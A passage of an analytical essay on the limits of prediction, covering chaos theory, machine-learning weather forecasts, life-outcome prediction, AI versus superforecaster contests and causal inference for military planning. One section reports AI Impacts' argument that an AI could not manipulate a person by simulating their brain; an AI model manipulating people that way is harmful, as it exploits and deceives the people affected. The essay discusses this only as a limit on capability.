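A forecaster can make d smaller by measuring more accurately or by inferring more from the same measurements, but T depends on the system. Because d is inside a logarithm, large gains in accuracy extend the horizon only a little. Measurements a thousand times better add ln(1,000), or 6.9, Lyapunov times. A second thousandfold improvement adds another 6.9, for a total of 13.8. A forecaster whose starting error is one hundredth of what he can tolerate sees 4.6 Lyapunov times ahead, and to see twice as far he must cut the error to one ten-thousandth of what he can tolerate. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, likewise says that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only "logarithmic returns".

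The formula assumes a perfect model. A flawed model adds new errors as it runs, so real forecasts fail earlier than the formula predicts. Better modelling can make up this difference, but it can't extend the forecast past the horizon set by the starting error.

Lyapunov times differ enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that the Lyapunov time for the churning of rock in the Earth's mantle is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there does not limit any forecast that people need. Pinball is at the other extreme. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a simplified table on which a ball moves at constant speed between three round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an uncertainty the size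 of an atom into one the size of a disk.

Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would make its velocity less certain, so the pinball forecast would still fail after a similar number of bounces. No intelligence could therefore predict the ball's path more than a few seconds ahead.

The table applies the formula to both systems. The weather column assumes that errors double every day, as they do for large weather patterns in some models.

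| Improvement in the starting measurement | Extra Lyapunov times | Extra days of weather forecast | Extra pinball bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 20 | 8.6 |

The pinball column no longer applies once measurements are precise to the size of an atom. The estimates in the weather column may be too optimistic for a different reason.

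### Lorenz's finite horizon

According to the formula, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as he likes if he makes d small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that this is false for some systems with motion at many scales, such as the atmosphere, where gusts a few metres wide exist alongside storms a thousand kilometres across. He argued that two states of such a system that initially differ by a small observational error will within a finite time come to differ as much as two randomly chosen states, and that reducing the error would not lengthen that time. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that the very simple model in which Lorenz described chaos in 1963 could not address the question, because its equations do not describe how flows at different scales interact.

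The mechanism, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises, is that errors double faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. Some invented numbers show why this produces a limit. Suppose that errors in weather features 500 kilometres wide take four days to spoil the forecast for features twice that size, and that the time halves with each halving of scale. A forecaster who measures everything down to 500 kilometres has four days. Measuring down to 250 kilometres gives him two more days, and measuring down to 125 kilometres gives him one more. The total is

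4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 8 days

and no network of instruments, however dense, takes him beyond the eighth day. In ordinary chaos, each halving of the starting error would keep buying the same amount of time.

Lorenz put the limit for the real atmosphere at slightly over two weeks, but his argument is less secure than its fame suggests. The main objection is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for a kind of turbulence they don't properly describe. The limit also depends on how much energy the small motions contain, and it disappears if energy falls off steeply enough towards small scales. Lorenz (1975) himself remarked that the theory guarantees the eventual loss of predictability but does not give its rate.

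The dispute was still open in 2024. In a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argued that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out so small a disturbance. The physicist Tim Palmer (2024) answered that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved Lorenz's effect. He also cited newer work suggesting that even the motions of single molecules might affect large weather patterns in a finite time. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raised a more practical doubt. They suggested that errors in the largest features, rather than errors that grow from the smallest, may often limit local forecasts. If so, better measurement of the large features would help more than Lorenz's theory implies.

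### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Machine learning can forecast weather well from past records alone, which sceptics had said was impossible. Current AI models learn from about forty years of records. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using far less computing. An earlier estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records applied only to a crude method, in which the forecaster looks for a past day that closely resembles today.

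The two-week limit is now in similar doubt. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked whether any starting state would let an existing AI model forecast much further ahead. They used GraphCast, a model trained on weather from 1979 to 2015, and tested it on 2020. For each forecast, they took the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at the start time, ran the model from it, and compared the result with the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and ran the model again. They did this first for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast in three-day steps.

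They repeated the procedure for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, fitting each forecast to the following 14 days. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the worst case improved by 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts to 32 days. These forecasts had practical skill until day 27.5 and a statistically detectable advantage until day 33. Earlier experiments with realistic physics-based models had put the limit at about 17 days in middle latitudes and somewhat beyond 20 days in the tropics.

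Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because Vonich and Hakim needed the following month's weather to find the starting state that would lead to it. They claim that such a state exists, but leave open whether anyone could find it in real time. They argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for thirty days.

But because the search uses the known outcome, it may find a starting state that compensates for GraphCast's own faults and is no closer to the true atmosphere. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by 21 per cent at four days, when the benefit peaked, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of that gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted data, but much of the improvement was evidently specific to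 GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) say they are now less certain that their earlier thirty-day result shows a longer natural limit. For 36 dates in 2017, they adjusted GraphCast's internal weights instead of the starting state. This cut the ten-day error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting state. They therefore could not tell whether the original error had come from poor measurements or from a poor model. Allowing a separate correction to the weights for each day cut the error by 87 per cent, but a method this flexible could more easily fit the accidents of one particular ten-day period.

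One of their experiments gives a more cautious measure of what better starting data might achieve. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. These changes reduced the error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. Even these figures depend on hindsight, and the two models may share some faults.

### More detail can make a forecast worse

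It is also unclear whether AI models reproduce Lorenz's effect at all. GraphCast is chaotic, and the difference between two runs that start almost alike doubles about once a day. But it lacks the very fast growth of the smallest errors, on which Lorenz's finite horizon depends. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may be realistic, because small disturbances may have only a weak influence on large weather patterns. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions.

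To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained some networks on complete data and others only on widely spaced records of the slow variables. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the other networks. The four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. The 1-hour version takes 24 steps to cover each step of the 24-hour version, so accumulated error may explain part of the difference.

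Their explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small motions on large ones, without tracking each small motion and its errors. If societies resemble the atmosphere in this respect, the analysts who tried to map an adversary down to individual officials might have made worse forecasts if they had succeeded. A model trained on coarse data may predict unusual events less well, though, since AI weather models have often forecast poorly when extremes were unlike anything in their records.

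Forecasters looking more than two weeks ahead have deliberately adopted the same approach. The model in *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) was trained to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It roughly matched the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the usual standard of comparison, and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports comparable skill from a model that makes its long-range forecast in a single step, after training on more than 10,000 years of simulated weather. Running an ordinary AI model for longer is less reliable. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine such models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

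Before AI arrived, forecasters could already predict some averages and large-scale patterns more than two weeks ahead, though not whether it would rain on a particular afternoon a month later. ECMWF's *Living with the butterfly effect* reported that its forecasters could predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead. By 2013 they could also predict the progress of a large pulse of tropical cloud and rain about 27 days ahead, a range that had grown by roughly a day each year since 2004.

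### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos that some tasks leave little room to outperform humans, even for a superintelligence, which people often assume could do vastly better at almost anything. They define a superintelligence as something with unlimited thinking power that still obeys the laws of physics, which is close to the superhuman modelling at issue here. Computers have long played chess far better than people, but everyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody, however intelligent, can plan a pinball shot more than a few bounces ahead.

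They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so forecasts of them fail too. They overstate the difficulty of forecasting the weather when they write that simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. That is roughly right for a single day's weather but wrong for the slower patterns that ECMWF was already forecasting.

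Heninger and Johnson's boldest claim is that some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time that AI Impacts puts at typically less than a second. By the horizon formula, scanning a brain a million times more accurately would add less than 14 seconds to a forecast of its chaotic activity. AI Impacts argues that even the most exact copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI therefore could not manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain and trying out one message after another.

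The step from neurons to behaviour is the weak part of this argument. A person asked to multiply seven by eight gives the same answer on Monday and Tuesday, although the pattern of firing in his brain is never quite the same. Chaos among neurons affects a decision only if small disturbances can tip it. AI Impacts concedes that some of the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic and that others may have predictable statistics. It also notes that researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity. The argument does count against predicting a minister's exact words next Thursday, but it has little bearing on predicting whether he will still support the war.

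In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, one reader raised a different objection. He wrote that the essay had merged two separate questions: whether an AI could know everything, and whether it could greatly outperform people. His example was an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able humans, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed, which would be far more capable than any human institution without being omniscient. AI Impacts partly agrees. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, but AI Impacts doubts this because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

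Another reply was that a good planner looks for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, people can't forecast rain a month ahead, so they build roofs. Expert pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, keeping it away from the disks where its path is chaotic. Others in the discussion pointed out that a person who can keep making small corrections may not need a long forecast to steer a chaotic system.

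Such replies do not change the prediction horizon. They show that a limit on prediction need not be an equal limit on power, but they do little to help EBO in its original form. Its chain of forecasts still fails if any one forecast fails, unless the planner can redesign the plan to avoid relying on the uncertain ones.

### From physics to war

Military writers had borrowed the language of chaos well before Mattis's 2008 order. The historian Alan Beyerchen argued in 1992 that Clausewitz had understood war as nonlinear long before the modern mathematics existed. Clausewitz compared the theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen pointed out that a pendulum swinging over three magnets moves erratically, and a tiny change in its starting point can send it along a different path.

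Jobbágy (2009), in *From Effects-Based Operations to Effects-Based Force*, used Clausewitz to argue against EBO. He argued that several causes usually operate at once in war, and that the further an effect lies from its cause, the more other factors a planner has to consider. Like Watts, he thought technology could not remove friction, and he concluded that commanders should rely more on learning and adaptation than on planning for particular effects.

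Both are arguments about how to understand war, and neither establishes that war is chaotic in the technical sense. A system can be nonlinear without being chaotic. An army that fights on after losing a fifth of its men and collapses after losing a third is responding nonlinearly, but an enemy who knew its break point could predict the collapse. To establish that war is chaotic, someone would have to show that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A physicist can show this for pinball by releasing the ball again from almost the same place, or for the atmosphere by running equations that he has good reason to trust. Neither method is available for war, because nobody can rerun 1943 with one more ball-bearing factory or write down equations that describe how German society behaved.

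Long records can sometimes replace repeated experiments, but only if the system keeps following the same rules while people observe it. Wars are short, and they change the states that fight them. Evidence of chaos is thin even for systems with better records. AI Impacts notes that many of the best examples of chaos involve fluids, because their physics is well understood, and that chaos is hard to prove in many other complicated systems. It thinks that traffic may sometimes be chaotic and that complicated food webs and markets probably are, to some extent. Kelly and Kilcullen described war as verging on chaos, but they had no Lyapunov time to put into the formula, and nobody has one now. A planner therefore can't calculate how far ahead a government's decisions can be foreseen.

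If chaos is present in war, it will limit some forecasts far more than others. Nobody could have predicted which of the bombers sent to Schweinfurt in October 1943 the Germans would shoot down, since that depended on clouds, timing and the aim of individual gunners. A good analyst could still have forecast heavy losses. The course of the attacks on Germany's synthetic oil plants also depended on thousands of unpredictable details, but repeated bombing would have reduced fuel output in almost any case.

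It is harder to say how far ahead a model could predict a ruler's decision to surrender, because the decision happens once and there is no average to forecast. If Milošević's choice in 1999 depended on a conversation in the final week of the bombing, even a superb model could have given only probabilities in March. If it followed from NATO's growing strength and his own isolation, such details would hardly have mattered, and the model might have predicted his surrender but got the date wrong.

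## How predictable are people and politics when the data are good?

Researchers can measure how well existing methods forecast what people do, although nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for a society. Some of their tests use far better data than any wartime planner has had, and involve predicting only what will happen without intervention. An effects-based planner must also predict how an action would change what happens, so a limit found in these tests would probably apply to the planner too.

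### Thirteen thousand facts about each child

Since about 2000, a study has followed children born in large American cities, with surveys at birth and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen. Matthew Salganik and colleagues used its data to run a prediction contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. According to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the data covered more than 4,000 families and 160 research teams took part. The teams received the data collected up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the household had gone through an eviction, a layoff or job training.

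The organisers scored the entries with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

The teams built their models on 2,121 families whose later answers they could see, and the organisers tested the models on other families. A model would score 1 if its predictions were perfect and 0 if they were no better than the average. The best prediction of grades used 12,942 facts about each child and scored 0.19 (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). Its typical error was therefore only about 10 per cent smaller than if it had given every child the average grade. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict, and the best entries only modestly beat an expert's simple four-variable model.

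To check whether the organisers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. These results come from half of the families, and the researchers plan to repeat the work on the other half.

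The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or steadily, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Complex models predicted height far better than a simple model that used only the child's sex, but adding the child's height for his or her age at nine to the simple model closed almost the whole gap. Scales that combine several survey questions were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (a median of 0.06 against 0.02), probably because chance variation in the single answers partly cancels out.

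### Where the errors came from

Lundberg and his colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions of grades had failed. They deliberately chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the best algorithm predicted. To interpret the interviews, they divided a model's average squared error into two parts. With Y for the outcome, X for the recorded facts and f(X) for the prediction:

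E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Children with identical survey answers still get different grades. The first term on the right, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, measures how much those grades vary around the group's average. The second term, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from the group's true average.

"Irreducible" here means only that nobody can remove the error using the facts in X. New facts might remove part of it.

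The interviews include examples of both kinds. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. The survey did not record this help. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and she got 3.75. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer did not show that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes called the police. The algorithm predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25. A modeller with access to more records could have known about both situations when the children were nine.

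Charles and Bella were hard to predict for a different reason: what affected their grades happened after the last survey used for the predictions, when they were nine. Charles attended an online school, and during the term whose grades were being predicted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His GPA was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered once his mother ordered him back upstairs. Bella began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Medical records sometimes show that a death is likely, but it's hard to imagine what data could have shown, six years ahead, that Charles would spend a term working in the basement.

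Learning error has a simpler cause, which is that the sample has too few families for the number of facts about each. Even if each of the 12,942 facts were a yes-or-no answer, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model limited to 1,000 facts and the interactions between pairs of them would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from about two thousand children. Adding families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, while adding facts would reduce the irreducible error but might make learning harder. An AI that had learned from millions of other lives could bring in knowledge that this sample lacks, though Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts have such knowledge.

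A low score therefore doesn't prove that better prediction is impossible, because the decisive fact may exist but be missing from the data. Cantrell and colleagues cite work by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population registry, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Someone who had seen only the registry results could have wrongly concluded that births were inherently hard to predict. A ruler's willingness to make peace is also an intention, but a ruler has more reason to lie about it than a prospective parent does.

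The interviews also give reason not to be too optimistic about collecting missing facts, because they did not turn up a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Lola's neighbour mattered in her case, but asking about neighbours might have done little to improve predictions for most of the other children.

### Running the same history eight times

In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that ran the same music market eight times in parallel. More than 14,000 visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

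All eight worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and visitors drawn from the same population, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that people liked best when they chose alone rarely did badly, and the songs they liked least rarely did well, but results for the rest varied widely. When the website ranked the songs by popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent, success became more unequal and less predictable.

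This is better evidence of a limit than a failed model would be, because the results differed between worlds. Before a given world opened, even perfect knowledge of the songs and the public's taste would not have been enough to name its winner. A forecaster would also have needed to know who would arrive, in what order, and what the first few would choose. That limit applies to forecasts made at the start, and anyone could have made a better one once the early downloads had come in.

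Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for a similar limit on Twitter, where they had an exceptional amount of data. They tried to predict the size of a cascade, the number of times users pass on a post, before anyone had passed it on. Their best models used information about the user who posted it, the content and the past performance of identical content, but explained less than half of the variation in cascade size.

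Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier model that explained about a third of the variation in how widely posts spread (R² of 0.34). On average, though, its predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98). The model could predict what kind of post tends to spread, but not which of two similar posts would. They took this as a sign that part of the error came from chance in how posts spread.

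They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. Predictions could be much more accurate than on Twitter if the posts were all of similar quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Small errors in judging quality, or slightly more variety among the posts, substantially lowered the highest possible accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy was probably close to what their models had already achieved, and lower still for social systems with poorer data.

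The simulation assumes that chance decides which users pass a post on. Real users have reasons, and a modeller who knew them well might predict some of their choices. The results support a limit on prediction for anyone who knows users about as well as Twitter did. That is already much better than an attacker knows most of an enemy's officials.

### Wars that continue and wars that start

Forecasts of armed conflict can look more accurate than any of these, mainly because wars tend to continue from one year to the next. In an invented example, 30 of 190 countries are at war this year, and by next year four of them are at peace and four others have gone to war. A forecaster who copies this year's list will be right about 182 countries, or 96 per cent, but will miss all eight changes.

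Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) called forecasting wars in previously peaceful countries "the hard problem", because such outbreaks are rare and give a model few examples to learn from. They looked for early signs by applying machine learning to the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. An effects-based planner also needs to predict changes, such as when a government that has refused terms for two months will accept them. A model can be right on almost every day of a war by predicting another refusal, and still miss the day the government accepts.

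### Scoring a probability

In forecasting contests, people give a probability for each of many such questions. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance of lasting until the end of the month scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it lasts and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

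The Brier score splits in the same way as the error in predicting grades. If p is the event's chance given everything that anyone could know, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A worse forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. Most of each score comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so forecasters of quite different quality can get similar scores, and a researcher who sees only the scores can't tell how much of the error better forecasting could remove.

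Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* notes that in the Fragile Families Challenge, only 6 per cent of the families used to build the models had been evicted. Someone who knew nothing about any individual family could give each of them a 6 per cent chance of eviction and get a Brier score of about 0.056, which sounds excellent. Forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or the scores are corrected for difficulty.

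### How AI forecasters caught up

The human standard in these contests is usually the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters were 60 days in advance.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data, because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half are "market" questions, which are taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites and more often require judgement about a single event.

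In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi AI's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them in early results on dataset questions.

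The forecasting website Metaculus runs a competition between a team of AI bots and a team of professional forecasters. The score is zero if the teams are equally accurate and negative if the humans are better. Metaculus also holds a seasonal cup of about fifty questions, open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the spring 2026 result, and the Hindustan Times reported the summer result.

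| Contest | Human side | Questions | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus team test, April to June 2025 | Team of professionals | 93 | −20.03 (95% interval −28.63 to −11.41) |
| Metaculus team test, January to April 2026 | Team of ten professionals | 99, all decided by May | −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) |
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | Individual entrants | About 50 | Third place; humans came first and second |
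| Metaculus Cup, decided 5 September 2026 | Individual entrants | About 50, over four months | First, second and fifth places |

The bots improved suddenly. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists their scores in the four team tests before 2026 as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, with no sign of progress. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform its professionals by the middle of 2027. In July, its forecasters still gave only a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

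The summer questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Entrants earned more points the longer their forecasts were close to the truth, so updating quickly helped. The winning bot came from Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

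Luck can affect results a lot over only fifty questions. The start-up Preseen, whose bot came third in spring, did not reach the top five in summer. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world. The team test is a tougher comparison, and the humans finished slightly ahead in it. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot on the questions that both answered.

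Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes the gains mainly to diligence. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. A human forecaster would often have made an informed guess instead.

### Objections to the claim of parity

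*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. It objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024, so the institute has to use statistical extrapolation to compare humans with models. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although earlier research had found that teams do better. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

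A more serious doubt is that the models may have been copying the market. For market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster a recent market price. That price is already a good forecast, so a system can score well by copying it, without having learned anything about the world. The answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, measured how much seeing the market price matters. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 50 is the score for always guessing even odds and 100 is perfect. On market questions, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after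 a correction for testing so many at once.

Cassi AI's system, with an index of 76.6, and the superforecasters, with 75.6, came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. On the 57 market questions with known answers from their round, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The best machine and the best humans probably both added something to the market's forecast, in about equal amounts, but the evidence for either is thin. Metaculus's team test prevented one form of copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

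Nearly all of these questions were settled within months, and they mixed politics with share prices and sport. They also called for unconditional forecasts, which AI systems have handled better than conditional ones. Estimating how well an AI could forecast a government's decisions in wartime therefore requires extrapolating from them.

### Near the ceiling or passing through?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had predicted a limit to this progress in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation matters so much. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams with simple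 automated tools. They thought chance causes most of the remaining error in forecasting, and that trained people are already close to the best accuracy possible.

The results so far are compatible with that prediction. A bot won the Metaculus Cup against individuals, while the professionals' team narrowly beat the bots' team. But a system that eventually becomes far better than people must also match them at some point on the way. In the Brier formula, parity means that (f − p)² averages about the same for bots and people, but it does not show that the term is close to zero for either.

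Human and AI forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best of both have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts attribute the underestimates to a single run of bad luck, since advances in AI tend to come together. If the cause was instead a flaw in the method, such as too much trust in past rates of change, then people and machines matched each other but both fell well short of the best accuracy possible on that subject.

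Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes Daniel Reeves's case that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling. In 2010 Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film revenues. This may be because little predictable variation was left for the markets to find. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, where many questions concern politics, the professionals improved on even odds by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' 0.04 in the sports study.

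That is a good reason not to infer the limit for politics from football, but it doesn't show that anyone can do much better than the professionals. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond human forecasters at about 70 per cent. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI about 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He gets possible limits for AI of 56 and 65 by comparing the next advance with earlier ones. The estimate depends on which earlier advance one expects the next to resemble, and he doesn't claim these numbers are more than guesses.

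Larger contests would help settle the question. The gap in the last Metaculus team test was 1.25 points, with a margin of error of 3.62. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, Metaculus would need about 830 questions instead of 99 to distinguish a gap of that size from zero. Humans and machines would have to answer the questions at the same time, with the humans free to work in teams and use tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor specified. If AI systems kept improving on such questions and clearly outscored the human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong.

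If AI forecasting stopped improving near the human level, there could be several reasons, including a shared flaw in how AI systems are built. The case for a ceiling on predictability would be stronger if systems with different designs settled on nearly the same probabilities and gained nothing from more computation. Lead time also matters. If an AI forecast as well 300 days ahead as superforecasters do at 60, the human record would not be the limit, even if both did equally well on questions about next week.

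Even a real plateau would apply only to the information the forecasters had. Entrants in the Metaculus Cup work mostly from public sources, whereas an attacker might have intercepted calls or an informant in the cabinet. Researchers could test how much this matters by having the same AI forecast a past crisis it knows nothing about, first using only newspapers from the time and then, in a separate run, adding the government's secret minutes. If the minutes greatly improved its forecasts, much of the apparent plateau would have been due to missing data. A very small improvement would suggest that an attacker with an informant in the cabinet still could not have predicted what the government was going to do.

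## Can a machine say what would follow from an action not yet taken?

Forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen. Someone planning to black out an enemy capital needs an interventional forecast, which compares what the government would do if he cut the power with what it would do if he left the power on. A forecaster can be excellent at contest questions and badly wrong about the planner's, because attackers don't choose their targets at random.

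### Seeing a blackout and causing one

Suppose an attacker could have cut off an enemy capital's electricity in each of 200 past confrontations. Half of the enemy governments were weak at home and half were strong. All the figures are invented.

| Government | Attacker cut the power? | Confrontations | Government conceded | Share that conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 80 | 56 | 70% |
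| Weak | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Strong | Yes | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Strong | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Sixty of the 100 governments whose electricity was cut conceded, compared with 20 of the 100 that kept it. This gap of 40 percentage points is large partly because attackers usually cut the electricity of governments that were already weak and likely to concede anyway. Within each kind of government, a blackout raises the chance of a concession by only 10 points. If attackers had cut the electricity in all 200 cases, 90 governments (45 per cent) would have conceded, compared with 70 (35 per cent) if they had never cut it.

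The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with the word "do". With Y for a concession, X for a power cut and z for the kind of government, the two probabilities are:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45

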